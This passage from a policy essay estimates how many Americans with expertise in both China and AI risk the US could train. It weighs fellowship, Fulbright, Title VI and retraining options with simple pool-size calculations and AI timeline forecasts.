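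Republicans lost ground in the November midterm elections, so the next Congress may provide more money. But a larger sum would train nobody if the White House again let it expire. For now, the proposal depends less on the size of the budget than on whether the administration will spend it.

Congress is more willing to fund language study when the money goes through the Defense Department. JNCL-NCLIS reports that the 2026 budget that cut Title VI also increased funding for one of the department's language grant programmes by 50%. This slightly improves the new fellowship's chances of being funded, since the proposal in China-US Focus calls for the State and Defense departments to fund it jointly.

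### What needs a decision more than money

The Fulbright programme is in a much stronger position. Congress gave it $273.4 million for 2026, and the House has since passed a bill with $287 million for 2027. The House rejected, by 348 votes to 79, an amendment from Lauren Boebert, a Colorado Republican, to cut that to zero, according to the Alliance for International Exchange's *Educational and Cultural Exchange (ECE) Appropriations*. These sums cover the whole world, and a China programme would take a small part of them. The obstacle to sending Fulbright scholars to China is Trump's executive order of 2020, which a president could reverse.

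Rosie Levine of USCET and Rush Doshi, a former National Security Council official, tried to get that decision onto the agenda of the September 2026 summit. In *America Is Losing the Ability to Train Tomorrow’s China Experts* (2026), published by the Council on Foreign Relations, they urged Trump and Xi to name Fulbright, Boren and the language scholarships in their agreement. They hoped that if Xi publicly endorsed a programme, his security services would leave its participants alone. Detention is rare, but Washington has designated two Americans who travelled to China for academic purposes, both academics, as wrongfully detained.

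At the summit Xi instead invited 100,000 young Americans to visit over five years. That is double his 2023 target, which Chinese state media say the country has already met (Ng). A week later, in *China opens door to 100,000 American students*, Kevin Chen of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore still described the American programmes as something that might one day return. According to Xiong, the two presidents agreed in Shenzhen in November to draw up an action plan for the relationship. The named programmes would fit easily into it.

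The two governments could also hold regular talks on education. The Straits Times lists new trade and investment bodies and better communication on AI risk among the results of the year's earlier summits, but no channel for education. Such talks would cost little and could help most with obstacles on the Chinese side that American money can't remove, such as visas and closed archives. Doctoral students would probably benefit most. But Beijing would want something in return, most obviously easier US visas for Chinese students.

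Clearer guidance on security clearances would also be cheap. The published rulings contradict the belief that any time in China rules out a government career, and clearer guidance could correct it. It would help less with real obstacles, such as an applicant's close friends in Beijing or a wait of several years. USCET accepts that the government can't say exactly what kind of study in China would be best for national security, and asks only for more detail on the clearance process and the contacts that cause concern.

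Other signals from Washington have made universities more cautious. Levine and Doshi say that new and unclear federal restrictions on ties with China led the University of North Carolina to end its study programme in China in August 2026. In October the Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, designated the Confucius Institutes in the United States a national security threat, according to Global Times' *China-US relations need stronger cultural ties*. The institutes are language centres backed by the Chinese government, and there are reasonable grounds to be wary of them. But a university lawyer who reads that announcement is unlikely to approve a new exchange because of a leaflet about clearances.

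### How many trainees a given pool needs

A simple calculation helps to compare the proposals. If the number of people in a field stays constant, the number who enter each year must equal the number who leave, so:

pool = entrants per year × average years in the field

A pool of 100 dual specialists who each stay five years needs 100 ÷ 5 = 20 entrants a year. A pool of 500 who stay eight years needs 500 ÷ 8 = 62.5, or about 63. Many trainees will go into business, law or some other part of government. If one in five stays in the field, then:

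62.5 ÷ 0.2 ≈ 310 trainees a year

Every input here is a guess. The figure of 100 resembles 80,000 Hours' old upper bound for a somewhat different group. Staffing a desk around the clock takes about five people, so 100 could keep one dual specialist on duty at each of 20 desks, which is probably more than the US government needs. A pool of 500 leaves room for think tanks, companies and universities. Nobody seems to have measured how long dual specialists stay or how many trainees become one. The answer depends heavily on both, as the table shows for a pool of 500.

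| Share of trainees who stay in the field | Trainees per year, five-year stays | Trainees per year, eight-year stays |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1,000 | 625 |
| 1 in 5 | 500 | about 310 |
| 2 in 5 | 250 | about 155 |

Keeping people for eight years rather than five cuts the training needed by more than a third. That is the best argument for a China career track, which would train few people itself but give those already trained a reason to stay. However, the track depends on an employer that has recently been dismissing such people. Chen doubts that returning students could contribute much to strategy while the government is cutting its own research units.

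The formula also hides how slowly a pool grows. Suppose it starts at 100, about 63 people join each year, and one member in eight leaves. Then:

pool after *t* years = 500 − 400 × (7/8)^*t*

That gives about 295 people after five years and 395 after ten, counting from the year when the first trainees finish.

### What the China proposals would add to the pool

The fellowship would cost $150,000 to $200,000 per person. If one fellow in 20 later moved into AI risk, which seems generous for a programme that never mentions it, each entrant would cost $3–4 million. A thousand fellows a year would supply 50 entrants annually, and if they stayed eight years, the pool would eventually reach 400.

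Doubling Title VI would do much less for AI because the programme covers more than 200 languages. Suppose the extra money paid for another 1,500 student fellowships a year, one in ten went to a student of Chinese, and one in 20 of those students moved into AI risk:

1,500 × 1/10 × 1/20 = 7.5 entrants a year

With eight-year stays, that would add about 60 people to the pool. It would be unfair to judge either proposal on this number alone, since a country also needs people who understand Chinese trade, law and public health, and people who speak the other languages. But general funding is unlikely to produce many dual specialists.

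Reserving some fellowship places for AI work would be cheaper. If 100 of the 1,000 fellows agreed to spend part of their time at an organisation that tests AI models, and one in five of them stayed in the field, they would supply 20 entrants a year. That would sustain a pool of 100 people if each stayed five years, at a total cost of $15–20 million a year. Including AI work in the fellowship's terms could therefore matter more than making the fellowship larger. This assumes that testing organisations would accept people with close ties to China, which security rules could prevent.

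Some proposals address AI but neglect China. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an expert body that Congress set up, recommended a national academy for government technologists. It also recommended a second National Defense Education Act, which would concentrate on digital skills, whereas the 1958 original funded languages as well as science. The closest existing programme to what is missing is the Oxford China Policy Lab's three-month fellowship, which teaches AI to people who already know China. It is small, and an American university or foundation could copy it.

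### Learning Chinese and learning about AI risk

The case for the Oxford lab's approach is mostly about time. The Foreign Service Institute's 88 weeks of Mandarin come to about 2,200 class hours. BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit in London, has run part-time courses on AI safety and governance that take about five hours a week for up to 12 weeks, so:

2,200 ÷ (12 × 5) ≈ 37

Learning Chinese takes about 37 times as long as a 60-hour AI course. A diplomat who finishes the language course can work in Chinese, but someone who finishes the AI course can only follow a discussion of model testing, not run a test. Reaching working knowledge of AI would probably take another six months or a year alongside people who run such tests. AI knowledge also goes out of date quickly, but repeating the course every year for eight years would take 480 hours, less than a quarter of the time Chinese takes.

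Published forecasts for advanced AI vary too widely to determine which training to fund. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers about when machines would outperform people at every task without help. The combined answers gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. On a similar question, about when machines could fully take over every occupation, the 50% date was 2116. AI has advanced quickly since then, so the researchers might well give earlier dates today. *AI 2027*, a scenario published by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in April 2025, is at the early end of the range, with AI systems taking over most AI research within about two years.

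A student with no background in either subject who starts in 2027 and takes the ten-year route to deep knowledge of both will be ready in 2037. A China specialist who starts studying AI the same year could be useful in 2028. If the early forecasts are roughly right, only the specialist will have had time to help. If the 2047 date is closer, the student will have ten years of work experience by then, and most of today's senior specialists will have retired.

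The two governments are already holding talks and building an incident channel, so they need advisers now, even if AI progress slows. That favours retraining existing specialists in the next few years, whichever of these forecasts one believes.

### What retraining would use up

Some of the best candidates for retraining are among the roughly 100,000 Americans who studied in China between 2011 and 2019, many of whom are now in their thirties. Suppose that one in a hundred reached professional Chinese and that one in ten of those would be willing to learn about AI:

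100,000 × 1/100 × 1/10 = 100 people

Both fractions are guesses, but if they are roughly right, a determined recruiter could assemble a pool of 100 people without sending anyone new to China. Some American citizens who were born in China and work in AI could join sooner, though clearance guidance written for exchange students would not change how investigators weigh their having relatives in China.

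Retraining also takes people away from other work. A China specialist who spends a year testing AI models stops following another subject, perhaps the Chinese armed forces or provincial politics. There are few younger colleagues to take over, so that subject may lose the only person who follows it closely. Her own knowledge also goes out of date. If she lived in Beijing in 2014, her friends there are now more senior and more useful, but she may not know which of them can still speak freely. She would need to visit regularly to find out, which is harder for anyone with a security clearance.

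The larger loss would come later, because far fewer Americans now study in China. At the same guessed rates, the 11,639 who studied there in 2018/19 would eventually supply about 12 dual specialists, and the 1,749 who went in 2023/24 would supply about two. Maintaining a pool of 100 people who each stay five years takes 20 new specialists a year, so even the old level of exchange would not have been enough without a deliberate effort to teach AI. At today's level, if Washington retrained 100 people in 2027, and each year one in eight left and two joined, the pool would shrink to about 45 by 2035. A fellowship that sent its first students to China in 2027 could begin replacing those who left by then, provided that the students also learned about AI.
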